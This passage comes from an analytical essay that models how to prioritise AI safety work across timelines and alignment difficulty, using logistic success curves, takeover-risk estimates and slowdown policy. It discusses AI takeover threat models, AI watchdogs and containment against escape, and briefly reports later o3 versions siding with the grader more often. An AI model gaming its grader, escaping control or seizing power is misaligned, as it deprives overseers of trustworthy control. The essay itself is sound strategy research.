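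Taylor's inputs show what would change if the reader is right. If China's chance of a decisive advantage stayed at 10% at every date and the United States picked up the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise to about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. With nothing else changed, 2035 would still lead 2045 by a factor of 1.6. But Taylor also gave 2045 lower figures for values and reflection, partly because of China. If those two figures also matched 2035's, the two dates would tie at 0.30.

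The objection could therefore weaken the case for 2035 over 2045. It doesn't help the case for 2027, because a lasting American lead would make the 2035 future worth 1.43 times as much as the 2027 one, up from 1.31.

### Estimates that could change overnight

Taylor and MacAskill warn that they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They at first expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, because short timelines seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds largely after considering China's growing chance of dominance. Taylor calls three of her four sets of numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection.

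2035's lead over 2027 comes mainly from the two rows that are hardest to check, good-enough values and good reflection. If Taylor and MacAskill had each given the two years the same chances on those rows, 2035 would lead by only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Their agreement that 2035 is best is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be, because they wrote the note together and used the same four conditions, and MacAskill took one of his arguments about reflection from Taylor.

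The case for including the value term is stronger than the case for these particular values. The term can also matter more than the table suggests, because the factor could be much larger than 1.3 or 1.6. Someone who thought that an early arrival would almost certainly end in a coup might value a future saved in 2035 ten times as much as one saved in 2027. That person would choose to work on 2027 only if doing so reduced risk by far more than working on 2035.

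### Work on futures without a takeover

Forethought tentatively recommends aiming at longer timelines, such as 2045, for trajectory impact. It thinks humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if AI comes late, so improving the future that follows is more likely to matter. It doesn't know whether improvements will be easier or harder to make by then. Better understanding and more resources would help, but the safety community would probably have less influence over whoever is building AI.

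The more dangerous an early arrival is, the more strongly the survival argument favours 2045. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 75% in 2027, the same improvement would be worth only a third more in 2045, even if survival were certain then. Someone who expected to have half as much influence in 2045 should then prefer 2027. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 20% in 2027 and 60% in 2045, the improvement is worth three times as much in 2045, and the same person should prefer 2045 despite the loss of influence. People who think takeover is unlikely therefore have little reason to favour 2045 unless they also think the future will be easier to improve later.

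Greenblatt doubts that much of the field's work should aim at improving futures where takeover is prevented. If that is right, the case for 2045 applies to only a small part of the field's effort.

A LessWrong contributor who disagrees on that point assumes a 75% chance of avoiding takeover and a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well if takeover is avoided. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of an extremely good future by 0.2 points, while adding one point to the 20% raises it by 0.75 points, almost four times as much. With MacAskill's 0.068 in place of the 20%, the ratio would be eleven to one.

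This comparison is limited because a point of one may be far harder to gain than a point of the other. One commenter agreed that work on shaping what happens after takeover is prevented is much more neglected, but thought it substantially less tractable. They added that almost everyone alive gains if AI doesn't take over, while efforts to shape what comes afterwards can turn into a contest over who gets what. Another asked why people shouldn't wait for aligned AI and ask it how to make the future good. A third answered that the people in charge might not ask. If so, the urgent work is on what determines who will be in charge, since many other questions could wait for aligned AI's advice.

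### If the danger continues

Forethought's calculation covers dangers over roughly the next century. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens to the value of preventing a catastrophe if high risk continues long after that. He begins with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

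*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r*, because it secures this century and a chance of later ones. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fr* to the chance of survival, so its value is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. But removing a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. The same cut is worth less in a more dangerous world because another catastrophe will probably follow the one prevented.

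Thorstad allows for an important exception, in which risk is high now but falls sharply once humanity gets through a "time of perils". He compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so staying alive until Monday is worth a great deal of effort. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do. His model assumes a 20% risk per century during the perilous period and 0.1% per century after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of life if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and about 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

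The value of preventing an AI takeover therefore depends on whether the survivors soon become safe. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect this are weak, including growing wisdom, greater wealth and settlements in space. He sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage every other risk. Such a body might concentrate power among very few people, which could conflict with Taylor and MacAskill's first condition.

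Continuing risk could also reverse the order of the dates. Taylor puts the chance of another catastrophe at 3% for 2027 and 4% for 2035, a difference that barely affects her result over one century. If the same risks recurred in every later century, Thorstad's formula would give the surviving world an average of 32 further centuries for 2027 and 24 for 2035. That would eliminate 2035's lead on Taylor's figures and put 2027 about 28% ahead on MacAskill's. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because both authors' figures include catastrophes short of extinction and both authors link much of the danger to the years before superintelligence. If superintelligence does end most of that danger, their century-long estimates already include nearly all of it.

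## How alignment difficulty changes the effect of extra work

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the difficulty of alignment barely affects the leverage of extra work, provided that someone could solve alignment in time. Two worlds that receive the same amount of work have about the same leverage, even if success is likely in one and unlikely in the other. Many people in AI safety instead think the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, flat where alignment is nearly solved or nearly hopeless and steep in between, so extra work matters most where the chance of success is about 50%.

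### The logistic curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, used this picture in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In this dialogue, an investor named Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give a few tips to the head of a company that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods but has barely thought about security. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be valuable.

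Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise its chance to 47%.

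In symbols, let *x* be the effort people put in, *d* the difficulty of the problem in the same units, and *k* how much each unit of effort helps. The chance of success, *p*, is then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))

When effort equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. Rearranging gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*(*x* − *d*)

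Each unit of effort adds *k* to the log-odds, wherever the project starts. To find what it adds to the probability, differentiate the first equation with respect to *x*. The slope is *k* exp(−*k*(*x* − *d*)) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))², which simplifies to:

added chance of success = *k* *p*(1 − *p*)

An extra unit of work therefore adds 0.25*k* when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09*k* when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01*k* when it is 1% or 99%. Work is worth about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

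A LessWrong commenter gave a reason to expect this shape. Suppose alignment succeeds if the research is good enough, and that the quality of the research depends partly on luck but is higher on average with more work. A little extra work then changes the outcome only if the research would otherwise have fallen just short, which is most likely when the chance of success is 50%. The logistic curve follows if luck has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. With a normal distribution, extra work would raise the chance of success about 15 times as much in the 50% world as in the 1% world, instead of 25 times as much.

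### Worse worlds for optimists, better worlds for pessimists

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research used the curve to advise people whose P(doom) is below 50% to focus on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people above 50% to focus on worlds that are better than they expect. He observed that many prominent alignment researchers were well below 50% and often worked on surprisingly bad scenarios for basically this reason. These researchers already agree that the scenarios are unlikely, so calling them far-fetched is not an objection to the work.

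For example, an optimist might give an 80% probability to a world where success is 95% likely and 20% to a world where it is 50% likely. That person's P(doom) is 14%. The impact weights are 0.038*k* for the easier world and 0.05*k* for the harder one, so the less likely world has the larger weight. If its probability fell below about 16%, the easier world would have the larger weight. Shlegeris's rule gives the direction in which the optimist should shift attention, but how far to shift depends on the probabilities.

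The rule has nothing to offer someone whose P(doom) is exactly 50%, and such a figure can hide very different worlds. In this invented example, the overall chance of success is 50%:

| World | Probability | Chance of success | Added by a unit of work | Share of impact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 97% | 0.029*k* | 16% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 0.25*k* | 68% |
| Hard | 40% | 3% | 0.029*k* | 16% |

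The middle world is the least likely of the three but holds about 68% of the impact weight. It would still have the largest weight if its probability fell to 6% and the other two shared the rest equally. The result is more sensitive to the chances of success. If those chances were 90% and 10% in the two outer worlds, the middle world's share would drop to 41%.

These shares apply only to small contributions, because a large one changes the probability of success enough to change how much further work adds. Suppose a breakthrough multiplies the odds of success by 30. It would raise the chance from 50% to 97% in the middle world and from 3% to 48% in the hard one. The gains are nearly equal, but the hard world is twice as likely, so a breakthrough suited to it would do almost twice as much expected good as one suited to the middle world. The expected good is equal when the breakthrough multiplies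 the odds by about ten. One researcher choosing a project should therefore look mainly at the middle world, while a funder hoping to launch a new field has better reason to consider the hard one.

When alignment is likely to be easy, people sometimes argue for extra work based on the size of the stakes rather than on how much the work would change the chance of success. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would turn out fine by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1%. According to the essay, 1% of something huge is still huge, but his top priority had arguably become 100 times less important. On the logistic curve, extra work is about 25 times less valuable at a 99% chance of success than at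 even odds, and nine times less valuable than at 90%. The work could still be more valuable than what he would do instead.

Alignment may also be easy in some worlds only because people are working on it. One forum commenter thought that alignment was on track and that most people outside Anthropic should do something else, but added that everyone would be in terrible shape if the whole field quit. Both can be true, because the value of adding one researcher at the current level of effort is a poor guide to what would happen if all the work stopped.

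### Measuring progress in bits

In 2022, Yudkowsky proposed judging actions by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. Christiano disagreed with most of the empirical claims Yudkowsky made alongside the proposal but liked the measure, because people with very different views about doom could agree on it.

Christiano imagined a major success in which researchers find a practical way to understand what a model knows, even when its concepts are alien to humans. This might lower his own P(doom) from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's odds of success would rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 1:49, a factor of about two. If a doubling of the odds counts as one bit, the breakthrough adds 1.2 bits to Christiano's odds and 1.0 to Yudkowsky's.

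In absolute terms, however, the breakthrough raises Christiano's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by one. They agree on how much it helps to solve the problem, and the tenfold difference comes from their disagreement about humanity's chance of survival without it.

Another participant compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a guess ten times as likely to work, which is 3.3 bits of progress. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials will find this more encouraging than someone who thinks it has ten, but they can agree on the amount of progress.

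Bits are convenient for comparing two projects aimed at the same world, but they are a poor guide to choosing between worlds. In the three-world example, doubling the odds of success in the middle world raises the overall chance of success by 3.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.1 for the hard world, even though the hard world is twice as likely. A planner maximising the average log-odds would choose the hard world and give up two thirds of the benefit.

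The measure also works only if people agree on what counts as progress. Someone who thinks, as Byrnes does, that dangerous AI will not be a language model might credit a new method for training language models with almost no bits.

### Crowded worlds and tractable ones

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, liked Shlegeris's illustration but doubted that it favored worlds with a 50% chance of doom in particular. He replied that if everyone else is working on those worlds, a newcomer should probably choose worlds with a 90% chance of doom.

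The logistic formula leaves out diminishing returns, because each unit of effort adds the same *k* to the log-odds whether it is the first or the thousandth. People tend to take the best projects first, so *k* falls as more effort goes into a world. In the three-world example, a project for the hard world is worth as much as one for the middle world if it adds 4.3 times as much to the log-odds. That could easily happen if the middle world has already received most of the effort. It is less likely if the hard world is hard because nobody knows what would help, since *k* is then low even for the first person to try.

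Steinhardt also thought it plausible that the problem is more tractable in a world with a 10% chance of doom than in one with a 50% chance. With equal crowding, the safer world would be the better choice if each unit of work lowered the log-odds of doom at least 2.8 times as much there. It takes a large difference in tractability to outweigh the shape of the curve, but research projects often differ by more.

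Much work helps in several worlds. Steinhardt's examples were ideas that generalise, recruitment, building skills and building organisations. A project that improves the log-odds equally in all three of the example's worlds has a total impact weight of 0.073*k*, compared with 0.05*k* for one that helps only in the middle world. The general project is better if it improves the log-odds in each world at least 68% as much as the specialised one does in the middle world. Steinhardt's condition was that the work should be neglected enough for people to develop their own ideas rather than repeat what mainstream machine learning would have done anyway.

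Shlegeris made a related argument for pessimistic assumptions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions, including the usual case where nobody is listening. Safety methods designed for a world where alignment is hard might likewise work in easier worlds, while methods designed for an easier world would often fail in a hard one.

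Steinhardt expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, which would leave no solution to carry over. He had run into this difficulty in his own work. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate a model's error on unfamiliar data without any correct answers to check against. The method's main assumption was that the data have three parts that are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed. Steinhardt later wrote that even this assumption was unreasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice. He still saw value in some worst-case research. He expected Redwood's attempt to make language models fully robust against attack to fail with the techniques available, but was excited about what it would teach people.

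### Logistic or logarithmic returns?

The three-world example changes under logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt derived from deep uncertainty about difficulty. If the worlds receive the same total work and the difficulty spans equally many orders of magnitude in each, an extra unit of work raises the chance of success by the same amount whether that chance starts at 3%, 50% or 97%. The impact weights then match the worlds' probabilities, and the middle world's share falls from 68% to 20%.

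The curves also give different results for early and late AI. In the earlier example, 100 researcher-years gave a 25% chance of success in the early scenario, and 10,000 gave a 75% chance in the late one. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year was 100 times as valuable in the early scenario. With the logistic formula, its value is 0.19*k* in both, so neglectedness is no longer a separate reason to work on early scenarios if the curve is used in this form.

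Part of the conflict comes from how broadly people define a world. If they know roughly how much work a world requires, they should expect an S-shaped curve, with the chance of success rising steeply around that amount. If "hard" covers everything from 1,000 researcher-years to a million, they are averaging many such curves and should expect a much flatter one, closer to Cotton-Barratt's.

The two models can be combined. If each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by about *c* *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*, where *p* is the current chance of success, *x* is the effort so far and *c* is a constant. Extra work still helps more when the area is neglected (small *x*) and when the odds are close to even (*p* near 1/2). This is probably closer to how research works than the plain logistic curve, because the thousandth researcher-year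 rarely improves the odds as much as the tenth.

Forecasters could help to choose between the curves by estimating the chance of success at several levels of effort. Take someone who gives 10% at the current level:

| Total effort | Logarithmic returns, difficulty spanning four orders of magnitude | Combined curve, odds proportional to effort |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the current level | 0% | 1% |
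| Current level | 10% | 10% |
| Ten times | 35% | 53% |
| A hundred times | 60% | 92% |

Such answers would show what people believe, which may be wrong. Better evidence could come from safety problems that researchers can already score, such as how often a model cheats on a programming task. Researchers could compare the success rate with the labour that went into improving it. If each extra unit of labour adds the same amount of log-odds, the plain logistic curve fits. If each doubling of labour adds the same amount of log-odds, the combined curve fits. If each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, returns are logarithmic. The result may still not apply to alignment as a whole, which people may get only one chance to solve.

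### Could modest effort be enough?

The effect of extra work depends as much on the world's position on the curve as on the curve's shape. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

In the success scenario he pictured, developers first build roughly human-level AI that does what they intend. Training on human writing might give a model the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a small amount of accurate reinforcement learning might be enough to make it act on that concept. Developers could add fairly simple safeguards, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, attacking their own models to find bad behaviour, or training models on their internal states.

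The safe systems, which might greatly outnumber the dangerous ones, would then have to keep them in check. They could do huge amounts of safety research, produce evidence that persuades governments to act, or find and patch security holes so quickly that even very capable AI could not escape. Karnofsky expected society to handle all this badly and leave many good measures undone, but he thought it might still avoid catastrophe.

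He concluded that the world is not stuck at the bottom of the logistic curve and that any improvement helps, including work on standards, security and public communication. He was arguing against people who think only a miracle can save humanity, and so want to gain time for one or recruit brilliant people who might produce it.

One of the conditions he was counting on has since weakened. In 2023 the most capable models had gone through very little reinforcement learning, which he saw as a good sign, though he guessed this would change. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, which is a reason to worry about the change.

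Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for human-level systems to help, it might need to form ambitious aims of its own to become that capable, or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right, but together they could still make success unlikely. If each has a 40% chance of being right, they are independent, and any one of them would prevent success, the chance of success is only 22%. Extra work at 22% is still worth about two thirds as much as at 50%, so his practical advice still applies even if he was too optimistic.

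Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, says he considers takeover more than 98% likely. The reply accepts that takeover is plausible but argues that the case for such a high figure does not hold up.

Part of his reasoning appears in the 2017 dialogue, where Coral insists that nobody can add security to a finished system, because every part an attacker can reach, and everything those parts interact with, has to be robust from the start. Her very optimistic minimum is that a secure version of a novel system takes 50% longer or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. So if everyone has the same tools, the careless project will finish first.

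A planner does not have to decide who is right before choosing technical work. At a 2% chance of success, an extra unit adds 0.02*k*, and at 10% it adds 0.09*k*. Someone who gives equal credence to the two figures will find 82% of the impact weight in the 10% world. If Karnofsky's world actually has a 40% chance of success, its share is 92%. Such a person should do technical work largely as if Karnofsky were right, while continuing to think it just as likely that he is wrong. (Yudkowsky recommends preparing for developments that could still rescue a bad position, which is a separate strategy with its own problems.)

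### Slowing AI where technical work is nearly hopeless

A world that is hopeless for technical research may not be hopeless for everything else. Suppose humanity can avoid a takeover in either of two ways. Researchers may solve alignment in time, with probability *p*, or governments and companies may hold back dangerous AI until someone does, with probability *s*. If the two are independent:

chance of avoiding takeover = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

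Adding one percentage point to *s* then adds 1 − *p* points to the chance of avoiding takeover, which is 0.97 points in the hard world of the earlier example, 0.5 in the middle world and 0.03 in the easy one. Multiplying these values by each world's probability gives the hard world 78% of the impact weight, the middle world 20% and the easy world 2%. The same planner should therefore aim technical work at the middle world and efforts to hold back AI at the hard one.

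The disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky makes little difference here, because an extra point of *s* is worth 0.98 points if the chance of technical success is 2% and 0.90 points if it is 10%.

A temporary slowdown helps by giving researchers more time. If each extra year doubles the odds of success, a three-year delay adds 17 percentage points to the chance of success in the hard world and 39 in the middle one. A ten-year delay adds 94 points in the hard world and 50 in the middle one, so the longer delay helps the hard world more. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that the world should delay superintelligence until 2040, since people could slow it down but not prevent it. The assumption that the odds double every year is optimistic, though, because some safety research may need the more advanced systems that a slowdown would postpone.

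Technical research can make a slowdown more likely. Christiano has argued that even proof that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and people would find it easier to agree not to build one. If alignment is hard, a researcher might therefore achieve more by demonstrating the danger than by trying to remove it.

All this assumes that campaigners can change *s*, which probably has an S-shaped curve of its own. If the chance of effective limits is 1% however hard the technical problem is, campaigning for them achieves as little as technical work in a 1% world. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They thought it would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work.

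In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on these limits. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had suggested that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as their common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity would be easy to game.

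These statements are easy to make. In the same document, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the limits it proposes would evolve, with companies passing each threshold once they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal is better evidence that slowing AI has become respectable to discuss than that any company will slow down.

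Congress has moved further since September. At that point, three AI bills were in play, including a proposed ban on superintelligence, and none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

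By early December, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act directly addressed the pace of AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would let a government body require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. The draft has only one Republican backer and is far from a majority, but Hashim and colleagues also report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Together, these developments are a reason to raise *s* from negligible to low, which makes extra campaigning considerably more valuable on an S-shaped curve.

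The bill's timing may be a bigger problem than its level of support. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Greenblatt's forecast implies a little under a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, superhuman AI researchers will probably have arrived in 2027. If alignment is hard and AI this capable comes that soon, campaigners would need the emergency powers or an agreement among the companies, because the rest of the law would take effect too late.

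## Weighing every scenario or assuming a winnable one

Early AI with hard alignment, the case in which most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect too late, is one of four worlds that result from dividing timelines into short and long and alignment into moderate and hard. A planner can compare the four by combining each world's probability with its chance of success, *p*, and the total amount of work it will receive:

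impact weight = probability × *p*(1 − *p*) / total work

The middle term is largest where success is an even bet, and dividing by total work favours neglected worlds.

### Four worlds in one table

The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from any forecast. "Short" might mean that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2030, and "long" might mean that this happens later. Long worlds receive three times as much total work as short ones, roughly what five extra years would add if the field's accumulated work grew 25% a year.

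| World | Probability | Total work | Chance of success | Impact weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, moderate | 0.3 | 1 | 60% | 0.0720 | 60% |
| Short, hard | 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 0.0180 | 15% |
| Long, moderate | 0.2 | 3 | 85% | 0.0085 | 7% |
| Long, hard | 0.3 | 3 | 30% | 0.0210 | 18% |

Long timelines get about 25% of the weight and hard alignment about 33%, although each has a probability of 50%. The planner should therefore look first for projects suited to the short, moderate world. The long, hard world is just as likely but gets less than a third as much weight, mainly because three times as much work will go into it. If all four worlds received the same amount of work, the weight would be split almost evenly between short and long timelines.

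A project gets credit for the weight of every scenario in which it helps. One that produces results quickly and works at either level of difficulty can help in scenarios that hold 75% of the total weight. One that works at any date, but only if alignment is moderately difficult, can help in scenarios that hold 67%.

A more pessimistic planner might agree on the probabilities of the four worlds but put their chances of success at 10%, 1%, 50% and 5%. The weight on long timelines then rises to about 42%, and the weight on hard alignment falls to about 13%. Most of the change comes from the long, moderate world, whose share rises from 7% to 33% because the pessimist gives it a 50% chance of success, whereas the first planner thought it was nearly safe already.

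### Two arguments from P(doom)

Delaney gives two arguments from P(doom) that reach opposite conclusions. If doom is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on those. If doom is very likely, AI probably arrives late in the few worlds where humanity survives, so work on long timelines may do more good.

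In the first argument, Delaney suggests that half of all doom might fall within the earliest 20% of possible arrival dates. That would be true if, for example, the risk were 20% for those dates and 5% for all later ones, which gives a P(doom) of 8%. But for someone whose P(doom) is 85%, the earliest dates would contain less than a quarter of it even if doom were certain at those dates.

Both arguments approximate the *p*(1 − *p*) term. When success is almost certain, *p* is close to 1, so the term is close to 1 − *p*, the chance of failure. Neglectedness aside, the scenarios that contribute most to the overall chance of doom then get the most weight. When success is very unlikely, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the term is close to *p*, and the most weight goes to the scenarios that contribute most to the overall chance of survival.

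The next table adds an optimist, who puts the chances of success in the four worlds at 90%, 60%, 99% and 95%, and assumes that failure always means doom.

| | Optimist | First planner | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) | 13% | 54% | 85% |
| Share of doom in short worlds | 87% | 56% | 55% |
| Share of survival in long worlds | 55% | 57% | 78% |
| Share of impact weight in long worlds | 7% | 25% | 42% |
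| Share of impact weight in hard worlds | 66% | 33% | 13% |

Delaney's first argument works well for the optimist, who should aim almost entirely at short timelines. His second argument moves the pessimist towards long timelines, but not far enough to favour them. Long timelines account for 78% of the pessimist's chance of survival but less than half of the impact weight, because they receive three times as much work as short ones. With equal work, they would have 69% of the weight. The pessimist should favour long timelines only if they will receive less than about 2.2 times as much work as short ones.

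The first planner cannot use either shortcut. Most of the probability of doom is in short-timeline worlds and most of the probability of survival is in long-timeline ones, so the two shortcuts would lead the same person to opposite choices.

Both arguments also depend on the S-shaped curve. If returns were logarithmic instead, and difficulty were equally uncertain in every world, the *p*(1 − *p*) term would disappear. All three planners would then give long worlds 25% of the weight and hard worlds 45%, however worried they were.

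Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, came to focus on long timelines because of its high P(doom). In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It continued to support some technical research but made public communication and policy its top priority.

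MIRI was trying to make the timeline long, whereas Delaney's argument takes the timeline as given. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a long halt, and humanity survives 60% of the time with a halt and 5% of the time without one. Worlds with a halt then account for 57% of the total chance of survival. But raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point adds 0.55 points to that total, while raising the chance of surviving after a halt by one point adds only 0.1. A pessimist who expects survivors to have had long timelines may therefore have urgent work to do, since a halt has to come before dangerous AI. Slow projects that would help after a halt are a less obvious choice.

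### Is alignment harder if AI comes soon?

In the first table, alignment is hard in 40% of short worlds and 60% of long ones. The first planner still gives short worlds a lower average chance of success, 40% compared with 52% for long worlds, because less work will have been done in them. So a planner can believe that early AI is easier to align and also more likely to end in disaster.

The main reason to think early AI is easier to align is that it will probably be a language model, which learns about human values from human writing. Suppose alignment is 40% likely to be hard for language models and 80% likely to be hard for any other kind of AI. If early AI is 95% likely to be a language model and late AI is 50% likely to be one, then alignment is hard in 42% of short-timeline worlds and 60% of long-timeline worlds. These figures nearly match the table's.

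Forethought, which raised this argument, still thinks takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines. One of its reasons, the extra resources for safety, is already in the table as total work. The other two, a slower takeoff and more accumulated knowledge, concern difficulty. For example, advances in cybersecurity could make AI easier to contain without more safety work.

The table shows how these opposing views affect the share of impact weight in long worlds. It varies how often alignment is hard in short and long worlds while keeping each difficulty level and each timeline at 50% overall.

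| Alignment is hard in | Optimist | First planner | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of short worlds, 60% of long | 7% | 25% | 42% |
| 50% of both | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% of short worlds, 40% of long | 4% | 26% | 57% |

The link between timelines and difficulty makes almost no difference to the first two planners, but it determines which timeline the pessimist should favour. The pessimist sees little hope in either hard world, so most of the weight is on the moderate worlds. If those become more likely under one timeline, the weight shifts towards that timeline. People with a high P(doom) therefore have the most reason to find out whether today's methods are unusually safe.

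The case for safety is strongest for a model that learned mostly by imitating people. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, so the case may already be getting weaker, and even a language model that arrives in 2028 may differ from the models that made it persuasive.

### Weighting and conditioning

A planner who *weights* by impact considers every scenario but gives more attention to those where work matters more. A planner who *conditions* on a winnable scenario assumes it is the real one and ignores the rest. People easily confuse the two approaches because both focus on scenarios where effort can change the outcome.

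A forum post from May 2023 illustrated the difference with a made-up scale of political appetite for AI regulation, from 0 to 10. The probability of each value falls linearly as appetite rises, reaching zero at 10. The chance of success follows a logistic curve with a scale parameter of 1.5. Extra effort matters most near the middle, because with too little appetite any regulation that passes will be too weak, and with a great deal good regulation will pass anyway.

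If the curve is centred on 5, the weight at a given appetite *x* is proportional to:

(10 − *x*) × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − 5)/1.5))

This peaks at about 4.2. The range from 4 to 6 has a 20% probability and contains about 35% of the weight. The post gives a peak of about 4.6 and puts two thirds of the weight in that range, but no obvious reading of the curve produces both numbers. A normal bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 peaks near 4.6 but puts half the weight in the range. A steeper logistic curve puts 64% there but peaks at about 4.8.

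The corrected figures strengthen the post's argument. Someone who assumed that appetite would be between 4 and 6 would ignore about 65% of the available impact. To include two thirds of that impact, they would have to plan for everything from about 2.8 to 7.2, which has a 44% probability. They would also miss that 3 has more than twice the weight of 7, because effort is equally useful at both but 3 is more than twice as likely.

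Ignoring a world does little harm when its weight is tiny. The optimist can ignore the long, moderate world, which has under 1% of the weight. The first planner would leave out 40% of the weight by assuming the short, moderate world. A planner has to weight the worlds, at least roughly, to know whether it is safe to assume one.

### How assumptions accumulate

Yudkowsky had already warned against assuming a winnable scenario in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. When Coral gives up on the drone company and its head, Mr. Topaz, Amber replies that perhaps she should assume Coral is wrong, since she can win only if that is true. Amber admits she says this whenever winning looks unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

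Relying on several assumptions is a problem because their probabilities multiply. Three independent assumptions, each 30% likely, have a less than 3% chance of all being true. A plan that works only if all three hold must do about 37 times as much good in that world to match an ordinary plan that works equally well in every world. Weighting by impact makes this factor explicit, but someone who has accepted the assumptions one by one, perhaps months apart, may never calculate it.

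The total is less extreme when the assumptions are related. If the first makes each of the others 80% likely, all three hold about 19% of the time. A planner can defend making all three assumptions, but only by working out how they are connected.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an essay published on 1 April 2022 and put humanity's chance of survival at close to zero. He considered the argument that people should bet on an unlikely scheme because everyone is dead anyway if it fails. He wrote that this argument could justify risking everything on at most one improbable assumption, and that people who reason this way usually don't track how many they have made.

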